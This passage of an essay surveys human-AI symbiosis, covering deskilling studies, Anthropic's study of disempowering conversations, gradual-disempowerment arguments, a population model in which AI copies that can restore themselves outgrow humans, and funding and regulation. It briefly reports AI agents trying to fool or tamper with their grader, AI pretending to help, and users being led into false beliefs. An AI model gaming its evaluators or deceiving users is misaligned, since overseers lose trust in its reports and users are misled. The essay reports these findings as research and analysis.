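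In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. That was 2.9 points higher than on the days without it, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own earlier rate, though the second difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that other trials have overstated the benefits of AI by making only the first comparison, because doctors who use AI get worse at the unassisted colonoscopies that serve as the baseline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without checking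 whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had been using AI.

Other changes at the centres could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustment. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy as before.

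*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was no better than their first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

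Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, they had become less attentive but kept their skill. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it. A hospital that uses AI every day and loses it for one morning is also more like the Polish centres than the Norwegian ones.

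*Augmentation or erosion?* calls the Polish result an early signal, which seems right. Some evidence even points the other way. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

### Skills that people never learn

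The Polish doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, but beginners who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 mostly junior programmers, who had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it.

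Programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on the test, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising an AI programmer needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things, or made sure they understood the code it wrote, scored much better than those who handed over the work. That is encouraging, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The test also came straight after a single short session. A programmer who uses the library for a year might catch up, or might keep asking the assistant and never need to learn it.

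### Conversations that weaken judgement

People can also hand over decisions about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways they would not otherwise have chosen. For example, a woman might describe an argument with her boyfriend and ask whether he is manipulative. If Claude says yes after hearing only her side, then writes a breakup message that she sends unchanged, Claude has done most of the judging.

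Severe cases of potential disempowerment were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and they rose over time for reasons the researchers could not establish. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

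The researchers measured the potential for harm, since they usually could not see what users did next or know whether the same users would have taken equally bad advice from a friend. The study also covers only one company's product. Still, the ratings are a bad sign, because a company that trains its systems to please users could unintentionally make this problem worse.

### Institutions that no longer need people

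AI companies and governments depend on people too. The companies need customers and electricians, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could remove this need. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People influence the economy, the state and culture through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping. They also have influence because these systems can't run without their work and cooperation.
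2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of their roles.
3. Competition pushes every company to make the switch.
4. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and people have less to bargain with.
5. These losses reinforce each other. Companies that don't need workers can lobby against the laws that protect them, and a government that lives on those companies' taxes has less reason to refuse.
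6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

The dependence could become one-sided without any AI system rebelling or seeking power. Suppose a government gets nine-tenths of its revenue from automated companies. It would no longer need an educated workforce to pay its bills, and a general strike would barely affect it. People could still vote, but the politicians they elected would depend on the companies for nearly all of the government's revenue.

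The main objection is that this is implausible if AI systems faithfully serve their users. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised it when the paper came out. People with loyal AI advisers could ask whether a new law would reduce their influence, and oppose it while they still had enough votes to block it. They could also own the machines. A pensioner with shares in an automated company can live on its profits even though the company doesn't need her work.

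This reply makes the outcome less likely, but loyal advisers don't remove the competition. Each company's adviser might correctly tell it that replacing its staff would raise profits, and each voter's adviser might correctly tell them that one vote changes almost nothing. Shares help only the people who own them, and only while the state protects their property. Norway's government kept serving its citizens after oil made it rich, but Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If people secure their share of the wealth and their control of the state while institutions still need them, they might keep both after that need has gone.

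### A model of two populations

The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when that would be true in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

One population is people and the other is copies of AI models. Each copy uses a fixed amount of computing power. Copies of the same model form a lineage and share its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either provides a service to people or uses everything it has to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call providing the service aligned behaviour, whatever the system's goals. Helping people reduces the number of new copies the AI can make by a fraction *c*.

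In each round, with probability *p*, a shock hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared weights. People then restore some of the copies. They restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward good behaviour. The AI may also be able to restore itself. Let *R* be its capacity to do this divided by people's capacity.

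Natural selection favours the lineage that grows fastest over many rounds. Growth multiplies, so a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything ends with nothing. Helping people therefore works like insurance, which costs a little in normal rounds and pays out after a shock. If people offer only restoration and no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *R*) / (2*s* − 1)

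with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, for any *s* above one half. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second shows how much of that value disappears when people restore selfish copies by mistake or the AI can restore itself. If people restore copies without regard to behaviour, selection favours no help at all, however much the AI depends on them. Butler was therefore only partly right, because the machines also need a reason to think, or at least to behave as if, kindness pays.

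### When people survive

Helpful behaviour can survive without being enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at a rate of

*g* + *L* × [*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

where *g* is the growth rate without AI, *b* is the benefit from helpful activity and *d* is the harm from selfish activity. *L* is the influence of AI on people's lives, which rises as AI copies become more numerous relative to people. As AI becomes very abundant, people survive if

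*f* > (*d* − *g*/*L*ₘₐₓ) / (*b* + *d*)

where *L*ₘₐₓ is the highest level that influence can reach. If influence has no limit and selfish activity does as much harm as helpful activity does good, AI has to be helpful more than half the time. This condition applies when the AI population could outgrow the human one without anyone's help. If the share then stays below the required level, the human population falls towards zero.

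In one of their simulations, shocks come in 10 per cent of rounds, helping costs 20 per cent of new copies, and people reward the right behaviour 98 per cent of the time. AI has to be helpful at least 32 per cent of the time for people to survive. From the formula for *f*:

| AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's (*R*) | Share of helpful behaviour (*f*) | Enough for people to survive? |
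|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | yes |
| 0.1 | 39% | yes |
| 0.3 | 20% | no |
| 0.6 | 0% | no |

In the simulation, a larger human population can restore more copies, so *R* falls as the number of people grows. Each run starts with AI that is not helpful enough to sustain people, but there is also too little of it to do much harm. If people multiply quickly enough, AI becomes helpful enough to sustain them, and their population keeps growing. If AI multiplies faster, it starts to harm people before it becomes that helpful. There are then fewer people to restore it, so selection favours even less help.

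Lo and Zhao show two runs that differ only in when the shocks happen. In one, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back, and people reached safety by the fourth generation. In the other, which had only one shock in the first generation, the human population declined towards zero. People reached safety within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

The result changes if AI cannot restore itself at all. In another simulation, people rewarded the right behaviour only 80 per cent of the time, and AI was helpful only 20 per cent of the time. The human population shrank until too few people were left to restore AI after shocks. The AI population then collapsed, and the human population recovered.

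### The assumptions that matter most

The most important assumption is that AI could repair and reproduce itself without people. If it couldn't, it would need to keep enough people alive to maintain it, although that would not guarantee them good lives.

The simulations also leave out ordinary rewards, even though people pay for useful AI every day and not only when it breaks. In the model, a large enough reward for helpful behaviour makes AI helpful all the time, even if shocks are rare. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values in which AI could not restore itself. AI was helpful enough in 2.4 per cent of them without ordinary rewards, and in 36.4 per cent when the reward was a fifth of what a copy normally earns. Nobody knows the real values, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival.

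Rewards work only if people give them for the right behaviour. Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them, which suggests that customers may reward the wrong thing. Careful customers also face a free-rider problem. Someone who spends a week checking whether an AI system really helps people does all the work for a benefit that everyone shares. In the model, if careful people gain nothing extra, they die out, and helpful AI then disappears too.

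Harsher penalties for selfishness don't necessarily make AI copies more helpful. In one example, inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, and a copy they judge selfish loses a share of its offspring. Genuine help is the best strategy only if that share is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Selfishness works better when the penalty is smaller, and pretending to help works better when it is larger, because helpful copies are still penalised by mistake. Lo and Zhao note that in a 2026 test at OpenAI, AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

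Other assumptions make the model less realistic. Copies in a lineage behave independently, so some can help while others don't. If they all acted together, selection would generally favour either constant help or none. Only selection changes behaviour in the model, whereas a real developer can retrain an AI and replace every copy within weeks. Finally, the model tracks how many people there are but not how much say they have, and a country's population could grow for a century while AI made every important decision.

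Lo and Zhao also apply the insurance idea to people. Suppose that keeping the ability to work without AI means having 30 per cent fewer offspring, and that AI fails badly in 6 per cent of generations. Selection then favours keeping this ability 6/30, or 20 per cent, of the time. If failures become ten times rarer, the figure falls to 2 per cent. Offspring are not a natural measure of the Polish doctors' skill, but a hospital manager faces a similar choice. The more reliable the AI, the harder it is to justify paying for practice without it, and the less prepared the staff will be when it fails.

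### Whether a deeper merger would last

In October 2025, Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, discussed these dangers with an AI safety researcher who goes by plex. They agreed that ordinary symbiosis between people and much stronger AI would probably not last, because an agent that always tries to get more tends to beat agents that stop when they have enough. They disagreed about whether a closer union would be more stable.

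Tang hoped for symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new one. The standard example is the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy and descends from a bacterium that once lived on its own. Tang proposed starting with human communities, which would use AI to understand each other and make decisions together. Each community would then have its own AI steward, with limited powers and a duty to the relationships among its members. These communities would combine into larger groups, so that people remained part of whatever became powerful.

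plex expected people to become irrelevant inside such a union. A stronger agent can steer events towards situations in which it has even more control, and a group that stops consulting its slower human members can outcompete one that doesn't. A rule that every group must include people would not help much, because the most competitive groups would meet it as cheaply as possible. plex also doubted that AI stewards would keep to their limits, since systems without limits would make more money.

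Tang replied that countries had agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals before good substitutes were ready, and that the deadline had forced companies to develop the substitutes. plex thought that AI was worth far more than those chemicals, and that a group could hide its progress more easily than others could detect it. Both wanted strong common rules to stop groups from abandoning people. They also agreed that it would be a success if people could coordinate well enough to see that the next step was unsafe and not take it.

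The mitochondrion supports Tang's point about stability, since its arrangement with the host cell has lasted for more than a billion years. It is a less reassuring example for the weaker partner, because mitochondria have lost most of their original genes, many to the cell's nucleus, and cannot live on their own. They have remained because most complex cells need them. People joined to AI in this way would be safe only while they supplied something it could not easily replace, and even then they might have little freedom.

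Simulations could test part of the disagreement. Researchers could set up competing groups of strong and weak agents, let the strong ones ignore the weak, and vary how easily other groups could detect and punish this. Tang would expect some groups that kept listening to their weak members to survive without constant outside protection. plex would expect those groups to lose whenever cheating was easy to hide. plex also warned that small simulations may not predict the behaviour of an AI that knows it can defeat people.

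Evidence from real organisations would therefore matter more. Researchers could compare companies that keep people in charge of important decisions with similar companies that don't, and see which grow faster and which recover better from mistakes. They could also measure how much human work it takes to restore a major AI service after a failure. If that amount kept falling while hospitals and companies found it harder to manage without AI, the dependence would be growing one-sided.

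## Who could do the research, and with what money and rules

The US government paid for research on human-machine symbiosis in the 1960s, with Licklider himself in charge of the money.

### Licklider's office at the Pentagon

In 1961 ARPA, the US defence department's agency for advanced research, began a programme on military command and control, partly to find a use for a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed. Licklider took over the programme in October 1962. He persuaded his superiors that a commander's problems were mostly problems of working with a computer, so the military needed the same thing as the scientists. He then spent the money on interactive computing in general, and later said that the programme "really wasn't a command and control research program".

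His budget in 1963 was about $12 million (roughly $130 million at today's prices), less than 5 per cent of ARPA's total. By the time he left in 1964, he had started major work on time-sharing and networks and helped several universities set up computer science departments.

Russell (2001), in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, gives four reasons why such a small office achieved so much. Licklider concentrated the money on a few strong research centres. The military and the researchers wanted similar machines. The office was quick, and one administrator recalled that a researcher could start work the day after somebody had the idea. Finally, ARPA's director was busy with missile defence and nuclear tests and mostly left Licklider alone, which Licklider called "a kind of benign neglect".

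Much of this evidence comes from interviews that the people involved gave decades later, when they knew how well the work had turned out. The conditions would also be hard to recreate, because Congress rarely questioned what the Pentagon spent on science in the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

Building the network took pressure as well as freedom. In 1966 Bob Taylor, who then ran the office, got a million dollars for it after a 20-minute conversation, but many of the researchers he funded did not want to share their computers. Larry Roberts, who managed the project, told them the office would buy them no new machines until they had used up the capacity on the network. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two pioneers of AI, fought the plan but later came to like it because they could copy each other's papers. Somebody who wanted law firms to pool records of how they draft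 contracts might need similar leverage.

The office produced much of the equipment that Licklider had asked for in 1960, but it did much less towards his first hope, a computer that helps people work out what the question is. Nobody had to show that users thought better. The same administrator remembered that there was "no concern with relevance". This suited the researchers very well, but it meant that the office could succeed at time-sharing without anyone finding out whether it had achieved symbiosis.

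### Five bodies with different goals

The best-funded of the new bodies is humans&, a Californian company. It was three months old and had about 20 staff when it raised its first funding in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). Its law firm, Goodwin (2026), says the company wants to train AI models to collaborate better with people. One founder, Andi Peng, had worked at Anthropic and disliked its emphasis on models that work alone for hours. She thinks of machines and humans "as complementary", according to Futurism's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*. The founders described software similar to an instant-messaging app with AI in it, but had no product yet.

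The company humans& could do well as a business and still fail at its stated aim, for example if customers used its software to manage with half the staff. That failure would be less obvious than a business failure, but researchers could check for it by comparing teams that use the software with teams that use an ordinary chatbot, and by counting the jobs in both groups a year later.

Imperial College London has a research mission called SYMBIOSIS, which aims to understand and develop human and artificial intelligence together in real settings. Two of its listed goals have rough dates. It aims for AI as efficient as biological intelligence in the 2030s, and for a machine that makes people "feel understood" by the 2040s. Engineers could test efficiency by measuring the energy a brain and a machine use on the same task, though a machine that passed might just be a cheaper replacement for people.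 A survey could measure whether people feel understood, but they may feel that way about a machine that flatters them. Imperial reports no results yet on the mission's page.

ARIA, at Brown University, studies human and machine cognition together to make AI safe and beneficial for the people who interact with it, particularly in mental health. One of its projects would build "crash test dummies", simulated people on whom developers could test an AI system before releasing it. This is the most testable of the five bodies' goals. Researchers could predict how 500 real users will respond to a system, then compare the prediction with what the users do. They would have to check more than average accuracy, because a simulation could be right about 499 users and wrong about the one who is suicidal.

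Yamakawa's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter is at an earlier stage. It opened on 1 January 2026 with a council that includes neuroscientists, a legal philosopher and several entrepreneurs, and it asks supporters for donations. In his greeting, Yamakawa says the chapter will define its mission later. Until then, its only goal is the one in his manifesto, that people and AIs should flourish together and protect each other's well-being. Unless there were a catastrophe, people could disagree about whether the chapter had failed to meet that goal.

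The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, ran a grant round in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with applications due by 8 July. TsviBT, one of the people recommending grants, gives personal opinions in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) and prefers reprogenetics, which would let parents choose some of their future children's genes. The round's title could also cover AI assistants, and TsviBT is open to software but would set it "a large burden of proof". TsviBT does not know how to speed up brain implants.

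TsviBT wants to enable people to become geniuses but admits that this aim is "ill-defined", so most of the practical work would aim to raise IQ, which is much easier to measure. Researchers could then tell if the work had failed, but it would take years, because a child born in 2030 with carefully chosen genes would not turn 18 until 2048. A higher IQ would not by itself show that she got on well with machines.

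### How much money there is

| Who | Money | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider's office, 1963 | $12 million (about $130 million today) | One year's budget |
| humans& | $480 million | First funding round |
| ARIA | $20 million | US government grant announced in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2–4 million | Grants planned for the 2026 round |
| SYMBIOSIS and the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter | No figure given | |
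| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About $725 billion | Capital spending planned for 2026 |

The last figure comes from a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. The known sums for the new bodies add up to about $504 million, which the four companies would spend in roughly six hours. Using Goodwin's figure of more than $500 million for the humans& round, or adding the $252 million that Merge Labs raised for brain interfaces, would not change the comparison much.

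The comparison is rough because the figures measure different things. The figure for the four companies covers a single year's spending on buildings, chips and other equipment, some of which has little to do with AI. The same data centres run assistants that help people as well as agents that replace them. A young company may spend its first funding round over several years, and humans& will probably use part of its money to rent computers in data centres like these. The sum for the new bodies leaves out the people who work on interfaces and alignment inside the big companies, and most university research on how people use computers.

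Even so, humans& alone has raised more than three times what Licklider had in 1963, allowing for inflation, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for slow progress on tools that help people work with AI. The size of the round doesn't show that investors have great faith in collaboration, either. Fortune (2026) reported that rounds of $100 million or more had taken over 40 per cent of early-stage investment so far that year, so investors were putting similar sums into many kinds of company.

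About 95 per cent of the known money is in one business that has to earn a return. If its customers would rather automate, it will be under pressure to help them do so.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, business executives and policymakers all have too much reason to prefer automation. He argued that machines built to imitate workers take away their bargaining power, because their employers no longer need them. The owners of the machines gain wealth and then political influence, leaving the people who have lost out too weak to change the rules, which is why he calls it a trap. If a machine lets workers do something new, their employers still need them, so they can insist on a share of the gains.

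He also argued that automation alone creates less wealth than it seems to. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work they knew, they would have had free pottery and a lot of leisure, but no vaccines.

The argument is mostly theoretical, but *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, provides some evidence for the first step. It found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, especially where people mainly used AI to automate tasks. That fits Brynjolfsson's account, though companies might have cut those jobs for other reasons, and the study doesn't show that workers lost political power.

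Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb raised the best objection in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023). A machine that automates one person's skill can augment somebody else's. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which let thousands of people who had never learned the streets work as drivers. A funder who refused to support automation might have rejected satellite navigation.

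This makes it very hard to tell good research proposals from bad ones before anyone has used the results. It doesn't help the taxi drivers who had spent years studying, and Brynjolfsson could fairly reply that their loss of bargaining power is what he was worried about.

### Taxes on people and on machines

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo blamed part of the problem on the tax system. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), they estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 per cent in the 2010s, and about 5 per cent after a 2017 reform.

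Suppose a worker can do a job for $40,000 and a program can do it for $45,000. If taxes add 30 per cent to the cost of the worker and 5 per cent to the cost of the program, the company would pay $52,000 for the worker or $47,250 for the program. It buys the program, although the worker costs less before tax.

Their model implied that the best mix of taxes, with lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital, would raise employment by about 4 per cent. They recommended a special tax on automation only if governments could not make that change.

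These estimates describe the American economy before generative AI, so the 4 per cent figure may be well out of date. Many economists also worry that higher taxes on capital discourage investment, which would hold down wages later. The bigger problem for symbiosis is that the tax code classes both a coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer and an agent that replaces her as software, so raising the tax on software would make both more expensive.

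Cutting taxes on labour avoids that problem, because no official has to decide which programs count as symbiotic. It makes people cheaper to employ wherever they still add something to what the machine can do, but it would not help workers who add nothing.

### Leaving it to the market

Unger and Narayanan want to steer AI through a "bottom-up, market-driven approach". If collaborative systems work better, businesses that try them should do well and others should copy them. An advantage of this approach is that it can start without a new law or an international agreement. Some businesses have already turned from automation to collaboration, which is encouraging evidence, but they may have done so because of the faults of current agents.

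Competition may also push companies the other way. *Who's Driving your AI Transformation?*, a newsletter article, summarises economic research on an "automation arms race". A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings. The worker then spends less, but other companies bear most of the lost sales.

For example, suppose ten companies sell to the same town. Replacing one worker saves a company $20,000, and the worker's lost spending costs each of the ten companies $3,000. A company that does this alone gains $17,000. If all ten do it, each saves $20,000 and loses $30,000, so each ends up $10,000 worse off. Every manager can foresee this, but a company that keeps its worker while the other nine replace theirs loses $27,000 and saves nothing.

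The example assumes that the workers do not find similar jobs and that nobody else spends the savings. If prices fell, customers would have more to spend on other things, and the loss might disappear. So the arms race is possible, depending on how quickly people find new work. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) gives a simpler reason for concern. While companies are still working out how to reorganise around AI, they may prefer to buy equipment and automate part of the work, and put off widespread retraining of their staff.

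The market is a good way to find out which collaborative tools people like, but it does a poor job of protecting anything the buyer doesn't pay for, such as a junior employee's chance to learn the job.

### Changing institutions to suit AI

In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White want society to invest heavily in what the market neglects. They call this "reverse alignment", which means redesigning laws, schools, workplaces and other institutions so that people can use AI safely and share the benefits. Weyl and White work at Microsoft Research, and Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago.

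One of their proposals is to pay people for the data that trains AI. They argue that AI companies already know enough to set prices, despite the usual objection that nobody can say what one document is worth. The companies test how much a model improves with more data, which gives the total value, and they decide how heavily to weight each source, which gives a way to divide that value. Suppose new data made a model worth $100 million more, and lawyers' drafts had a tenth of the weight. A society representing the lawyers would receive $10 million and share it among them, much as music royalty societies do.

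A source's weight may poorly reflect its value, because a few records of rare mistakes could teach a model more than a million routine contracts. But even roughly calculated payments would give lawyers some income from a system that had learned to do their work, which would make Brynjolfsson's trap less severe.

Weyl and colleagues also suggest that governments, laboratories and companies lend each other staff, and that funders make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before it exists. Such promises helped to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. They work best when the buyer's requirements are clear, as they are for a vaccine, which must pass a trial. For symbiosis, a health service could promise to buy a diagnostic system if doctors using it diagnosed better than both the system alone and other doctors, and if, after a year, they could still diagnose as well without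 it as they did before.

Their evidence is mostly historical successes. One is the ARPANET, and they describe Licklider as its leader, though he had left ARPA two years before Taylor got the money. They emphasise its open and cooperative way of setting standards. But Roberts had to pressure the universities to join, so a coalition of volunteers may not be enough.

They are more frank about India's digital identity and payment systems, which gave hundreds of millions of people access to banking, but failures in the identity checks also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest. They also admit that most of the coalitions formed around "smart cities" just over a decade ago struggled to deliver, and observe that experts from different fields often disagree about what problem they are solving. That is the strongest objection to a grand programme for symbiosis. A funder would do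 better to pay for the pieces separately, starting with those that have a clear test.

### A legal duty to keep people in charge

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making collaboration compulsory. Its Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule it and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

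This duty was due to apply to uses such as recruitment, education and credit from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

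There is therefore no evidence yet on how well the European duty works, and the evidence on similar rules is discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight such policies require. He argued that the rules can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and shifting the blame to the person overseeing it. The medical trials in which doctors did worse than the AI alone suggest that a required reviewer could also add mistakes.

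The duty also has purposes besides accuracy. If a program rejects someone's job application, she may reasonably want a person who can hear her side and reverse the decision, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than the program. The law gives her a better chance of finding someone with that authority.

The Act does not specify how many of a system's mistakes the overseer has to catch. Regulators could ask companies to plant errors in realistic cases and report how many their overseers noticed and how many correct decisions they reversed. Psychologists and computer scientists already know how to run experiments like that, and they have until December 2027 to agree on the method.
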